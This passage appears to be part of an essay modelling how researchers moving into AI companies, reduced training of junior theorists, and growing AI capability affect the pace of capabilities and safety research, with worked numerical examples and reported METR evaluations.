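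Exceptional ability could make the effect much larger. If each mover were worth ten ordinary researchers after learning the field, and five before, all the figures in the table would rise tenfold. Capabilities progress would then speed up by 2 to 4%, and safety progress by 2.5 to 10%. A 10% gain saves about five weeks a year. But someone would have to show that theorists are this good at AI research.

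**A small field gains more from each person.** Each newcomer is a larger share of it and probably duplicates less of other people's work. If 5,000 people are working on capabilities, somebody has probably tried most of the obvious ideas. A field of 1,000 is more likely to have important questions that nobody is working on.

The table assumes that both fields respond equally to extra labour, which may be wrong. Theoretical safety research needs few chips, so a 2% rise in labour there could bring nearly 2% faster progress. Experimental safety teams may be shorter of compute than capabilities teams, in which case new people would help them less. Outsiders know little about which teams are shorter of compute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through the project.

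Faster growth does not mean that safety catches up, either. Suppose safety researchers need a year to learn how to control each new generation of models, and a new generation arrives every year. If the pace of capabilities progress doubles, they have only six months. Speeding up safety research by 1% shortens the time they need by less than four days. They could close the gap only if AI roughly doubled the pace of their work or if companies slowed down.

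The faster pace also means that researchers miss more progress while they are learning. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a theorist who takes three years to become fully productive misses what used to be six years of progress. Some of what the theorist learns in the first year may be out of date by the third.

### Fewer juniors, fewer experts later

The loss of training from routine work could eventually slow progress more than the departures do, though this effect would take longer to appear. Leading theorists spent years as students on calculations that an agent can now do for a few dollars, and much of that work was useful mainly as training. A student who spends three months on a calculation and gets it wrong twice learns which steps tend to fail, and twenty years later may sense that a colleague's result can't be right.

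A professor deciding whether to take on a student has little reason to count the value of the student's later judgement. The professor pays for the student's time now, but that judgement will mostly benefit other people, perhaps at another university. This didn't matter much when the student was also the cheapest way to get calculations done. Now an AI agent is cheaper, so professors may train fewer students than their field needs.

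For example, suppose the 1,000 leading theorists each spend 30 years at that level, so about 33 need replacing each year. Suppose also that training a replacement takes ten years, and that universities now cut their intake by 40%. The number of new theorists holds steady for the first decade, because the people finishing their training started before the cut. In the second decade only 20 arrive each year, and by the end of it the group has shrunk to about 870. That loss of about 130 is greater than the 100 who leave for AI companies, and universities can't reverse it quickly.

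Losing elite direction reduces output more when routine labour is plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 13% loss of elite direction cuts output by about 7% if routine labour is 1, but by 13% if it is 100.

AI might also make training better. A doctoral student with several agents can choose a problem, see the outcome within a week and choose another, whereas earlier students might have finished two or three projects in an entire degree. That could teach judgement faster than years of algebra did. But it would work only if students can tell when an agent has made a mistake, and people may learn to do that by doing calculations by hand. Universities could test this by having some students do part of their early work without AI, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

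The effect takes so long to appear that there are few early signs to watch. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at hiring. If AI companies laid off junior research engineers while recruiting more research scientists, that would suggest they expect AI to take over the junior work first. It would also mean fewer people getting the experience needed to become senior scientists.

### If AI supplies the direction too

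All of these calculations assume that people do something AI can't. One recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do, and lets that human-only share shrink as AI improves. A simple version shows how long people would go on mattering. The elasticity is 0.5 and AI labour is 100 times human labour:

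| Weight of human-only tasks | Research output | Gain from doubling human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 98% |
| 10% | 9 | 85% |
| 1% | 50 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 5% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |

Even when human-only tasks have a weight of 1%, doubling the number of people who do them raises output by a third, because the rest of the work can't proceed until those tasks are done. People would become less important sooner if they could spend all their time on the few tasks left. In either case, where researchers choose to work matters until AI can do nearly everything, and then quickly stops mattering.

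In November METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI had not reached that point. According to Bot Mutiny, the assessment concluded that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". METR also tested judgement directly for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

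Both tasks are hard to turn into training exercises because their answers can't be checked automatically, which is a reason to expect slower progress on direction than on coding. But people have underestimated AI here before. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the human experts in TasteVal.

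If AI comes to supply good direction, the number of human researchers will have almost no effect on the pace of progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can fully replace a researcher, research labour is the number of people plus the number of AI copies a company can run. With 5,000 people and 100,000 copies, the 40 effective researchers that the pay-led split adds to capabilities would increase labour by 0.04%. Compute would then limit the pace, because it is needed both to run the copies and to test their ideas.

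This could happen before most of the theorists have finished learning. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. One company's trend is weak evidence for a date, but if the extrapolation proved right, a theorist who moved in January 2027 would spend about a year at half productivity and then make no measurable difference to the pace of progress.
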